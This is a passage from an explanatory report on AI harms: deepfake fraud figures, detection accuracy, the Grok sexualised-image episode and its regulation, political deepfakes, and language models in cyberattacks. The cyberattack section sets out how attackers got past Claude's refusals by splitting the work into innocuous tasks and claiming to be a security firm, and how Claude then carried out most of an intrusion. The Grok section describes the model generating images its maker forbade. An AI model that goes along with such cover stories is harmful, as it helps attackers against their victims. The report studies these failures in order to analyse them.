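The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and many victims surely never learn that a voice or an email was synthetic. But the label can also overstate the total, because someone who lost money on a fake AI trading program would presumably mention AI even if the fraudsters used none. This could matter a great deal for investment fraud, which makes up most of the total.

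The label covers AI-written messages and fake celebrity endorsements as well as cloned voices on the phone. The FBI's closest figure for voice cloning is the loss from distress scams, a little over $5 million. SecureWorld presents the $13 million in employment fraud losses as the result of deepfake interviews, but the FBI defines employment fraud as cases in which people believe they have a real job and lose money. Much of the sum may therefore have come from jobseekers cheated by fake employers, and it may not include the harm to companies that hired impostors.

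One case can also greatly change totals this small. A loss the size of Arup's would have made up about 85% of the $30 million for business email compromise. It is too early to measure a trend, because the FBI's comparison tables for older victims show that it did not record the label in 2023 or 2024.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million, and the group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The group therefore seems to assume that victims underreport AI fraud at the same rate as other fraud. If so, its estimate adds no evidence about how much fraud involves AI.

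### How well people and software detect the fakes

People do better than chance at recognising most fake voices and videos, but not well enough to protect a large payment. The largest listening test, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgements through an online game with fakes from 138 systems. Barrington and colleagues used voice clones of 220 people, and *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested people on videos.

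| Test | Participants | Correct on fakes | Correct on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong (voices) | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Barrington and colleagues (voices) | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (videos) | 195 | 72% | 79% |

Müller and Choong's players had the most trouble with fakes from commercial systems, recognising 61.3% of them. This is very close to the result of Barrington and colleagues, who also used a commercial system. People do worse with still images of faces. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies, many of which found that untrained people performed close to chance on high-quality fakes.

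People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. Participants in the video test were as sure of their answers about fake videos as about real ones, although they misjudged the fakes more often.

Oddly, players in Müller and Choong's test recognised only 64.1% of real voices, compared with 72.7% in a similar test in 2021, while accuracy on fakes barely changed. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of all recordings. They may well be right, but the real recordings seem to have come from different collections in the two tests, which could explain part of the drop. If people have become more suspicious, that is also a problem, because an employee who distrusts every voice will doubt a manager with a real emergency.

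These tests measure whether listeners can tell that a voice is artificial, but a fraud victim usually wonders who is calling, if they wonder at all. In a separate experiment, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of recordings to 304 people without telling them that some were synthetic. The listeners judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. Tang and Groh found a lower rate, 59%, but their listeners matched two different real recordings of the same person only 69% of the time. In both experiments, clones were slightly less convincing than the real voice.

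The context of a scam might make synthetic voices even harder to detect. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), listeners heard the openings of scam calls in human and synthetic voices and classified only 37.5% correctly, worse than guessing. The study had only 22 listeners, two human speakers and two stock AI voices, so the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general.

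Software can do much better, but its accuracy depends on the type of fake. Müller and Choong's own detector was right 94.5% of the time, but 83.7% of the time on one family of newer speech generators. Both work at the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, and Müller also works at Resemble AI, a voice-cloning company. They acknowledge that detectors often fail on fakes from systems that were not in the training data. Hasan and colleagues found that many leading face-video detectors did markedly worse on fakes made with modern methods. In *FakeParts* (2025), which used partly altered videos, 80 people averaged 75.3% accuracy, better than every automated method tested.

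Even 94.5% would be awkward on a phone line. Suppose that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and that the detector makes errors equally often on real and fake voices. The share of its alarms that are correct is

0.945 × 1 / (0.945 × 1 + 0.055 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0017

or about one alarm in 580. Staff would soon learn to ignore it. The same detector is more useful for a rare and important event, such as a request to move millions, where a false alarm costs only a second phone call.

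### Misuse, weak procedures and missing consent checks

May and colleagues classed every deepfake in their overlap group as misuse, which is usually right for the generator, since it worked as designed. The victim's procedure fails because it treats a voice or a face as proof of identity. That shortcut was tolerable when imitations were difficult to make. But a voice is not secret, and unlike a password, it can't be changed after someone copies it.

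The label "pure misuse" fits less well when the victim's procedure is an AI system that malfunctions, such as face recognition software that accepts a swapped face.

A common reply is that toolmakers share the blame if they let customers clone any voice without evidence of the owner's consent. The misuse is easy to foresee, and only the maker can act before the clone exists. Consent checks were evidently missing or weak in at least one prominent case. Barrington and colleagues report that the person who made a fake recording of President Biden in January 2024 used ElevenLabs and was paid $150. More recently, Tang and Groh used a commercial tool from Cartesia to clone the voices of 100 public figures from YouTube recordings. Their university's ethics process had approved the study, but strict consent checks would presumably have stopped them, unless the company made an exception for research.

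The main weakness of this reply is that criminals can use open-source speech models, which anyone can run without asking a company. Müller and Choong's players recognised only 65.9% of the fakes from the family of models that dominates open-source speech generation, slightly more than the 61.3% they recognised from commercial services. A consent check at every commercial service would therefore deter casual fraudsters more than organised ones, some of whom would forge the consent.

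The lack of consent checks still looks like a design fault, since a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone. For a company, a more dependable remedy is a rule that nobody moves a large sum based only on a call, because it works whichever tool the criminal used. Families rarely have such rules, and a parent who hears a child crying for help will struggle to come up with one. Consent checks may therefore matter more for distress scams than for frauds like the one against Arup.

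## Sexual and political deepfakes of real people

A sexual deepfake can do harm even when every viewer knows it is fake, because the person in it never agreed to appear that way. Voice-cloning fraud, by contrast, has to fool someone to succeed. Better detection therefore does little for the victims of sexual deepfakes, and disputes over these images are mostly about who could have prevented them.

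### Who supplies what

A sexual deepfake usually depends on several parties. A developer trains an image generator. Someone else uses it to build a "nudify" service, which is a website, app or chatbot that makes a clothed person in a photo look naked. App stores, advertising systems and social networks bring the service customers. The user chooses the victim and supplies the photo.

The program keeps the face and the surroundings and generates a body from patterns in its training images, since it can't recover what is under the clothes.

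Many of these services rely on openly released image models, the kind that Li and colleagues found were used to make sexual deepfakes. Anyone who runs a copy can remove its filters and train it further on pornography, and the maker cannot recall it. This makes nudify services easy to restart after a takedown. Most customers probably would not set up such a model themselves, though, so the shops and networks that lead them to a service have some power to limit its use.

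Online platforms do not always keep nudify tools out. *The Deepfake Watchlist* (Ahmed, 2026), a weekly bulletin from the deepfake detection company Resemble AI, summarises a Wired investigation of one such app, Kromix. In August 2026 Kromix ran 32 advertisements on Meta's platforms, aimed only at men, and some stayed up for as long as 46 hours. Meta said it had removed more than 340,000 advertisements for nudify tools between late 2025 and early 2026. Apple removed Kromix from its App Store within hours of Wired's inquiry, and said the app had added the prohibited features after passing review. *Sexualized images on X* (Marsh) reports that X has also carried posts promoting such tools.

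Hoffmann's term "harm by design" fits Kromix because its purpose is to undress people. It is less clear whether the term fits Grok, because Grok is a general-purpose chatbot.

### How Grok flooded X with sexualised images

xAI, which develops Grok, has belonged to the same corporate group as X since March 2025. Users outside the group requested the images, but the group made the model, ran the service and owned the network on which the images appeared.

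The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the most detailed chronology. In March 2025, xAI let people generate images through @Grok, an account that X users can address in a public thread. About a month later, @Grok could also edit images. It posted the results in the thread, where they were public by default. A new model in July was better at preserving the face in the original photo. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted. The button led to Grok's website, where users could edit the picture and download it or post it on X.

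Over the following days, users asked @Grok to undress large numbers of women and some children. Grok accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

Several outsiders tried to measure how many sexualized images Grok generated. The research group AI Forensics (2026) collected 20,000 images from @Grok. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a one-day count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the two largest estimates, from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit.

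| Count by | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images showed people in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour |
| New York Times | Nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | About 3 million sexualised images |

Converted to hourly rates, the last two come to about 8,300 and 11,400. The CCDH classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images as sexualised, partly with the help of AI, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made:

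12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a sample this large, the sampling error is only about 1% of the total, but the definition of what counts as sexualised matters far more. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with pictures of invented ones. It also includes people in swimwear. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised output, and the number of people undressed without consent must be lower.

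The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This estimate is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could add further error. On 15 January, 29% of the child images in the sample were still accessible. AI Forensics reported that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this share includes some 18-year-olds and pictures that were not sexual.

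Even the lowest of these rates is extraordinarily high. A New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) compares Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, which hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people. X reported removing just 126 posts by 6 March, but that figure covers only complaints it upheld from users in Canada, so it is a very poor guide to how many images existed.

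### What the companies changed

On 28 December, the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing, and X started its crisis protocol. On 8 January, xAI blocked @Grok from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and limited its image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January, xAI extended the block to the chatbot inside X and to Grok's separate app and website.

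The changes on X reduced the share of @Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that this share was below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But Grok's app and website could still produce far more explicit pictures, including full nudity. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Wired found in June that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women, although researchers told Wired that the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people.

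X told the Canadian regulator that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator replied that it did not know the original number of violations.

### Misuse by users or failure of the product

The companies present the episode as misuse by users. X warned in January that people who prompted Grok for illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Both companies later told the Canadian regulator that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate" and that "adversarial users" had bypassed the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) reports that xAI suspended more than 52,000 accounts in 2026 and sued a user whom it accuses of rewriting prompts until Grok produced explicit material.

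This argument has some merit, because the users chose the victims and knew what they were asking for, and xAI's rules already prohibited sexualising children and showing real people "in a pornographic manner".

But if about two thirds of Grok's images were sexualised, the safeguards were failing against far more than a few determined attackers. Many of the images may not have broken xAI's rules, since a picture of someone in a bikini isn't necessarily pornographic. In those cases, users misused a product that worked as designed, and the design was the problem. In the cases involving children, Grok did what xAI had forbidden. The episode therefore includes both misuse and misbehaviour under May and colleagues' definitions.

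The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected the companies' argument in June 2026. It reasoned that they needed the consent of the people depicted because they had collected the photos and had built and hosted the tool as part of a business. It also criticised xAI's privacy assessment, which had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk and had not considered that large numbers of users might ask for them. xAI had not assessed @Grok separately, because the account involved no new processing of data. The regulator thought it should have, since @Grok published its output to everyone who could see the thread.

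Riverfront Times cites press coverage of an internal xAI analysis which suggests that no filter can fully prevent sexual images of children while the model can still make explicit images of adults. This is plausible, because the model can combine what it has learned about sexual images with what it has learned about children's appearance. However, stopping @Grok from posting edited photos in public threads did not require a perfect filter. The public posting was a product decision that the companies could have reversed on the first day, but they took 11 days from the start of the crisis protocol to restrict the account. The companies are to blame for the scale and the publication, though users are to blame for what they requested.

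### Investigations and rulings up to December 2026

Canada's privacy regulator recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with its conclusions and declined to suspend the generator, but agreed to its other recommendations, including annual outside audits. The regulator recorded the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. Its head, Philippe Dufresne, called for privacy laws that include fines and the power to issue orders.

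In January 2026, the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had still not reached a decision in early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a potential risk. She argues that a platform should not be able to leave an integrated service out of these reports at will. She also doubts that the EU's new ban on nudification tools, which took effect in early December, will do more than firm enforcement of existing law.

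Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, is asking a similar question in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it has not yet made a finding. The case leaves out xAI because UK law limits Ofcom's power over image creation by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026). This is a significant gap because Grok's app and website produced the most explicit material.

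US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images without consent, or to threaten to, and requires platforms to remove them. Indicator's *Musk sues Minnesota over synthetic nudes law* reports that Minnesota went further and banned nudification technology itself, with fines of up to $500,000 per image. The company sued, calling the law "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech" and pointing out that its terms already prohibit nudification. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and it took effect on 1 August. Minnesota's approach puts the responsibility on the party best placed to prevent the images, but it is also the most likely to make a general image generator refuse lawful requests, because a single mistake could be very expensive.

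Some victims have sued too. In one class action against xAI, a Wyoming woman says her stepfather used Grok to turn her childhood photos into more than 7,000 sexual images.

### The count of 821 deepfake attacks

The data behind Tom's Guide's August 2026 article *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* do not support its headline, which linked Grok to most of the attacks.

The count comes from the *2026 Midyear Deepfake Threat Report* by Resemble AI. The company examined 1,760 news reports and identified 821 attacks in the first half of the year, of which 137 involved sexual images of adults or children. Its database merges reports of the same incident. The 87% figure for Grok is a share of the files that Resemble could count and trace to a particular tool, so it doesn't show how many of the 821 attacks involved Grok. Riverfront Times puts the total number of these files at about 3.46 million.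 The CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images is 87% of that number, so the share seems to come almost entirely from one nonprofit's estimate of one event.

By late September 2026, Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* held 273 cases of sexual deepfakes of adults, 146 of which targeted private individuals. Private individuals were also the targets in 234 of its 244 cases of sexual images of children. News coverage favours celebrities, so the true share of private victims is probably higher. Resemble sells deepfake detection and has an interest in large totals, but that would not obviously distort the share of victims who are private individuals.

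### Political deepfakes and their effect on voters

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their votes for November. The US communications regulator fined the consultant behind the call $6 million, but a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Biden won the primary easily even though his name was not on the ballot. The call may have kept some people at home, but it had no apparent effect on the result.

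By 2026, some politicians were posting deepfakes under their own names. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, published videos that made his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, appear to say things she had not said. Wisconsin requires a notice that such content is AI-generated. According to Ahmed, the posts carried only the words "Made with Grok Imagine", and it is unclear whether that meets the requirement.

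Some political deepfakes are also sexual. In spring 2026 a fake image showed the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie, and she condemned it as an attack on her reputation, according to Plushcap's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026).

Evidence that deepfakes change votes is thin. In survey experiments, the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented Americans with invented scandals about politicians. Deepfake videos convinced many of them, but no more than the same stories did in text or audio.

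Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion after studying 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024. Half had no deceptive purpose, and they judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. A misleading crop or caption is often enough to mislead people. In June 2024, a cropped video made Biden seem to wander away from other leaders at a G7 summit, when he had turned towards a parachutist outside the frame. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, a US nonprofit, which found that simple edits were about seven times as common as AI-generated content in the misinformation it counted about the 2024 US election.

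This is a good argument against treating AI as the main source of political deception, but it does not rule out that deepfakes sometimes matter. In a race decided by one percentage point, the result would reverse if just over half a percent of voters switched from the winner to the runner-up. An experiment would need about 77,000 people in each group to get a margin of error of half a point, so the usual studies could easily miss an effect of that size. They also measure what people believe soon after viewing a deepfake, not how they vote. On this evidence, deepfakes seem unlikely to have large effects but could have small ones.

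Doubt about genuine material may be the more lasting problem. Resemble AI reports that in July 2026, people dismissed a real photo of Senator Mitch McConnell as AI-generated after a fake one had circulated. Simple edits, such as a crop or false caption, can't create this doubt as easily because they leave a real original that someone can find.

### Harm without physical injury

The people depicted in the Grok case describe serious harm, although definitions of safety that centre on accidents and injury would leave out almost everything in it. Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, found that users had made Grok show her in a bikini and in lingerie. In AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026), she calls it an "assault" and recalls wanting to hide. The Canadian regulator lists further risks to victims, including blackmail with sexual images,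 grooming and job loss.

Financial loss is also a poor measure of the damage, because little of it appears as money already lost. According to Riverfront Times, Resemble verified only $6.95 million in direct losses but estimated potential civil liability at up to $2.24 billion, though the second figure is speculative.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident fits deepfakes better because it includes violations of legally protected rights. Its monitor lists the Canadian decision as *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026), citing privacy violations and harm. Counting harm to dignity could make every insult a safety incident unless there is a limit. That limit is fairly clear for sexual deepfakes, which involve an identifiable person, a particular image and an absence of consent. It is less clear for political deepfakes, because ridiculing the powerful is a legitimate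 use of the same tools.

Loss of public trust fits these definitions least well. The OECD's mention of harm to communities could cover it in principle, but a loss of trust has no single victim and usually no date. A database can record the fake photo of McConnell, but it has no obvious way to record that people then refused to believe the real photo.

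## Language models as tools in cyberattacks

Breaking into a company's network takes several skills, and a criminal who lacked one of them used to need an accomplice. Language models can now supply some of each skill, and in a growing number of reported attacks a model has carried out much of the work itself. But a model's help often leaves no clear trace for the victim to find, so claims that attackers used AI range from well documented to little more than guesses.

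### What models contribute at each stage

Attackers usually start by researching which software an organisation uses, who works there and whom those people trust. They then need a way in, such as a deceptive message that gets an employee to give up a password (phishing) or a flaw in software that anyone can reach over the internet. Once inside, they look for working accounts and move from one computer to another until they reach something valuable. Finally, they copy data, steal money, or lock the victim's files and demand a ransom.

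Language models first became useful at the start of an attack, where the work is mostly reading and writing. A model can summarize public information about a company and write fluent messages to its staff in their own language. Cloned voices, as in the frauds on company executives, can make those messages more convincing.

Models also write and repair malicious code, and some can find flaws in software. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. HODL FM reports that Google has identified what it calls the first zero-day exploit developed with AI. The exploit got past two-factor authentication in a widely used system administration tool.

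To run an intrusion, a model has to work as an agent. Software called a harness passes the model the result of each command, and the model chooses the next one. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) counts 154 open-source harnesses built for attack. Twenty-six groups have used 14 of them in real attacks, and seven of those 14 harnesses have links to confirmed breaches. Many of the rest may be useful mainly to security testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission.

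How much a language model helps attackers depends a lot on their skill. Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, studied files and other traces that attackers had left behind. It found that novices could produce malicious tools, but with limited success, while skilled attackers built far more sophisticated ones. The security company CrowdStrike expects this gap to matter less soon, and warned in October 2026 that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

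So far, AI seems to have helped attackers mainly by making them faster. Sophos (2026), a security company with more than 625,000 customer organisations, concluded that AI was helping attackers carry out familiar operations faster, and found little evidence of entirely new types of attack.

### From assistance to running an intrusion

In the known cases from early 2024, hacking groups used ChatGPT only as an assistant. AI did not run any of the 27 attacks that Miessler's ledger records for that year.

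In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, noticed suspicious activity on its service. In a statement that November, reposted in Feedbagel's *Analysis of First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign Detected in 2025*, the company described the activity as the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Anthropic attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state.

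Seceon's *The First AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* reports that the group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into at least four, or about 13%. That success rate is low for a criminal who needs one particular victim, but it may be quite good for a spy agency that can try many targets with little effort.

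Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, according to Paraben, a maker of forensic software. Claude scouted the targets, looked for weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through the networks and copied data out. People chose the targets and, by Anthropic's estimate, stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign.

The share of the work Claude did in an attack is an awkward measure of its autonomy. If Claude took 1,000 steps in a campaign and people made six decisions, Claude would have taken over 99% of the steps, but the campaign would still have stopped without those decisions. A high percentage therefore means that the attackers saved a great deal of labour, but not that Claude could have run the operation alone.

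Claude also made mistakes. According to AI CERTs, a training company, it sometimes labelled public files as confidential. Anthropic said Claude claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. An attacker has to check such claims, which uses up some of the time saved by using the model.

Outsiders were sceptical, partly because they could check very little. Anthropic did not name the targets or disclose how it had identified the attackers, according to GRC Outlook. The AI Incident Database lists an Ars Technica article on the case headed "Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous". James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told GRC Outlook that the operation was not fully automated but showed that hackers can hand over major portions of their work. China's foreign ministry rejected accusations made without evidence.

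Anthropic's claim that AI was involved seems solid despite these doubts, but its exact percentage does not. Anthropic has records of what its customers typed and what the model did, so it is very well placed to know that someone used Claude for an attack. It can see much less of the victims' networks and of what the attackers did with other tools. It also had mixed incentives, since the case reflected badly on its safeguards but was a striking advertisement for what Claude could do.

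Anthropic later analysed a larger group of 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* reports that 33% of the actors in the first six months scored as medium risk or higher, and 56% in the second six months. Actors also shifted their use of AI towards later stages of an attack. AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%, while the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%.

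The OECD monitor's machine-written entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), describes the study as revealing a surge in AI-assisted attacks. The percentages cannot show that. Suppose that Anthropic had banned 300 accounts in the first half of the period, of which 100 were risky. If the risky ones stayed at 100 and the harmless ones fell from 200 to 79, the risky share would still rise to

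100 / (100 + 79) ≈ 56%

without a single extra dangerous user. Low-level offenders might have moved to free models, for example, or Anthropic might have got better at recognising serious ones. The shift towards work inside networks is somewhat more informative, because it matches what the espionage case and Miessler's ledger suggest. But a provider's sample includes only the people it caught.

OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a hacker set DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to attack targets on its own and also attacked manually with conventional methods. The autonomous attacks failed because they could not get past login checks, while the manual ones let the hacker run commands on victims' systems and steal data. The comparison is better than most because the same person was behind both kinds of attack, though the targets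 may have differed in difficulty. Near-autonomous attacks were possible by late 2025 but were still unreliable for some attackers many months later.

### Misuse and a failed safeguard in one event

The people behind the 2025 espionage campaign had to deceive Claude to get its help. Anthropic said the attackers broke the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests.

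This was misuse, because spies used Claude for a harmful purpose that Anthropic's rules prohibited. It was also a failed safeguard, because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work and it did the work anyway. The safeguard is the part that Anthropic could fix. The case belongs with jailbreaks in the earlier table of incidents by adversary and design.

The safeguard is difficult to repair because the cover story describes a real job. Security testers ask a model for many of the same things as criminals do, but testers have the system owner's permission, which does not appear in the request. A model that refused every such request would be of little use to testers. Researchers found the PHP flaws discussed below because they had a model that would look for them.

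Splitting up the work also makes refusal training less effective, because that training is mostly based on individual requests, and each piece may deserve an answer. The harmful pattern appears only across the whole series, which is easier to see for a provider that monitors accounts than for a model in one conversation. Anthropic's monitoring caught the campaign, but apparently only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets.

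Reports disagree about how much refusals help. Talos found that they gave little protection, since most of the actors it studied persuaded models to comply without any sophisticated technique. In the DeepSeek case, Western AI platforms refused the offensive tasks. A selection effect could explain some of the difference, because Talos studied what attackers left behind, and an attacker refused by every model would leave no such evidence. The hacker in the DeepSeek case got around the refusals by using a different model. The refusals may still have helped if that model was less capable, and the attacks made with it did fail.

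### How investigators establish that attackers used AI

Direct evidence of AI use includes a provider's logs of the attacker's account, prompts recovered by investigators, and malware that contacts a language model while it runs. The style of the code, such as the tidy explanatory comments that models tend to add, is weaker evidence because many programmers now write code with AI, and an attacker may have copied theirs. The weakest evidence is an impression that the attack was too fast, too large or too polished for people to have carried out without AI.

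*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a ledger that Miessler runs at hackingincidents.ai, grades attacks according to such differences. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 reported attacks since the start of 2023.

| Grade | What it requires | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and has evidence such as logs, prompts or a recording | 146 |
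| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code that a model seems to have written | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

The grades in this reference measure the strength of the evidence for AI use, so a well-known case can rank below an obscure one. Of the two similar fraud attempts covered earlier, the one on LastPass is confirmed because the company itself described it, while the one on Ferrari is only suspected because the reports came from unnamed people.

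An attack can count as "confirmed" without anyone independent having checked the claim. Of the 289 attacks, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. At most 57 of the 146 confirmed attacks can therefore have a second publisher, which leaves at least 89 without one. For most confirmed attacks, readers have to trust a single organisation, which may be selling security or a model.

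Often only the provider holds the logs, and it can't share them without exposing its customers or detection methods, so the lack of a second publisher doesn't suggest that a report is false. But an error in a single-source report is unlikely to be discovered.

The ledger also records how much of each attack the AI carried out. The AI assisted a human in 197 cases, ran the attack semi-autonomously in 67, and ran it on its own in 25 (about 9% of the total).

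| Year | Reported attacks | AI ran the attack, alone or semi-autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The growth in the total is hard to interpret, because the ledger counts published reports and AI providers may publish more of them than they used to. One disclosure can also produce several entries. All five attacks dated February 2024 involve hacking groups that used ChatGPT, and their entries appear to come from a single announcement.

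The growing share of attacks that AI ran is better evidence of a real change. Reporters and security firms probably find autonomous attacks more interesting than AI-written emails, which would exaggerate the share in every year. This preference alone is unlikely to have raised the share from nothing to 45% in two years, particularly when the agents that such attacks need were improving quickly. Still, the 45% figure comes from a ledger of AI-related cases, so it doesn't measure how common AI-run attacks are in general. The security company Rapid7 found AI in just 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, according to *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026).

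### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Security specialists were already calling the month "Black October" for its prominent breaches, and commentators soon linked the theft to AI.

The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft in a statement quoted by Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The US Secret Service also named the hacking group the FBI had identified, TraderTraitor, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denied any role.

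Binance published its own account on 3 November. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, summarises the sequence:

- In June, an engineer who wanted to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malware instead. Binance's security team caught it and replaced the device, but the hackers had already learned important details about the engineer and other developers.
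- In September, the hackers contacted a software engineer about a fake job. At the second interview they asked the engineer to download an assignment, which contained malicious code that Binance's protection software missed.
- By 20 October they were using that engineer's device to take over two more.
- On 29 October they reached the tools that control Binance's cryptocurrency wallets and used stolen credentials to send out almost $400 million. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed, then about 50 further transactions.

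Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion of the total. Binance said it had stopped 57 other attempts by North Korean hackers during 2026.

AI appears twice in Binance's account. In June, the bait was an AI product, though any popular program could have worked. Binance also lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. That phrase suggests that the hackers turned the company's own AI tools against it or used them to reach other systems, perhaps through prompt injection, though stolen credentials would have been enough. In McGregor and Grosse's terms, this would be an attack on AI. It is not evidence of offensive AI, in which attackers use their own model.

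The claim that the thieves used AI came from outside the company. In *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, Constantin (2026) cites security experts interviewed by Bloomberg, who pointed to the growing complexity and precision of recent attacks and thought hackers might be using models to research targets and deceive employees. The headline presents AI use as a fact, but according to the article, nobody has confirmed it. In a Fortune column, *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) finds no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack. Roberts still infers that the hackers at least used AI to improve their methods, because the attack was fast and the money then scattered into thousands of wallets.

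How much such an inference is worth depends on how likely the same signs would be without AI. In terms of odds,

odds of AI use after seeing a sign = odds before × P(sign if AI used) / P(sign if AI not used)

If a sign is about as likely either way, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly move. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic found that the thieves moved the money to a new wallet every 25 seconds and used about 12,000 wallets. At that pace, 12,000 wallets take

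12,000 × 25 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours

which is fast for a person but very slow for a simple script. The laundering shows that the thieves automated it, and thieves could do that long before language models existed. The fake interviews are no more telling. Greig notes that the tactics resemble dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years.

Even without these signs, the attackers probably used AI at some point in a campaign of several months. The ledger lists a confirmed case from February 2025 in which North Korean groups used ChatGPT to work on hacking tools, and it would be surprising if a well-resourced team had since stopped using models. The claim in the headlines, that AI caused the theft, is much stronger. It would mean that the theft would have been impossible, or at least much less likely, without AI, and nothing made public so far supports that. By the ledger's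 definitions, the attackers' use of AI in this case would be no more than suspected.

### The PHP flaws

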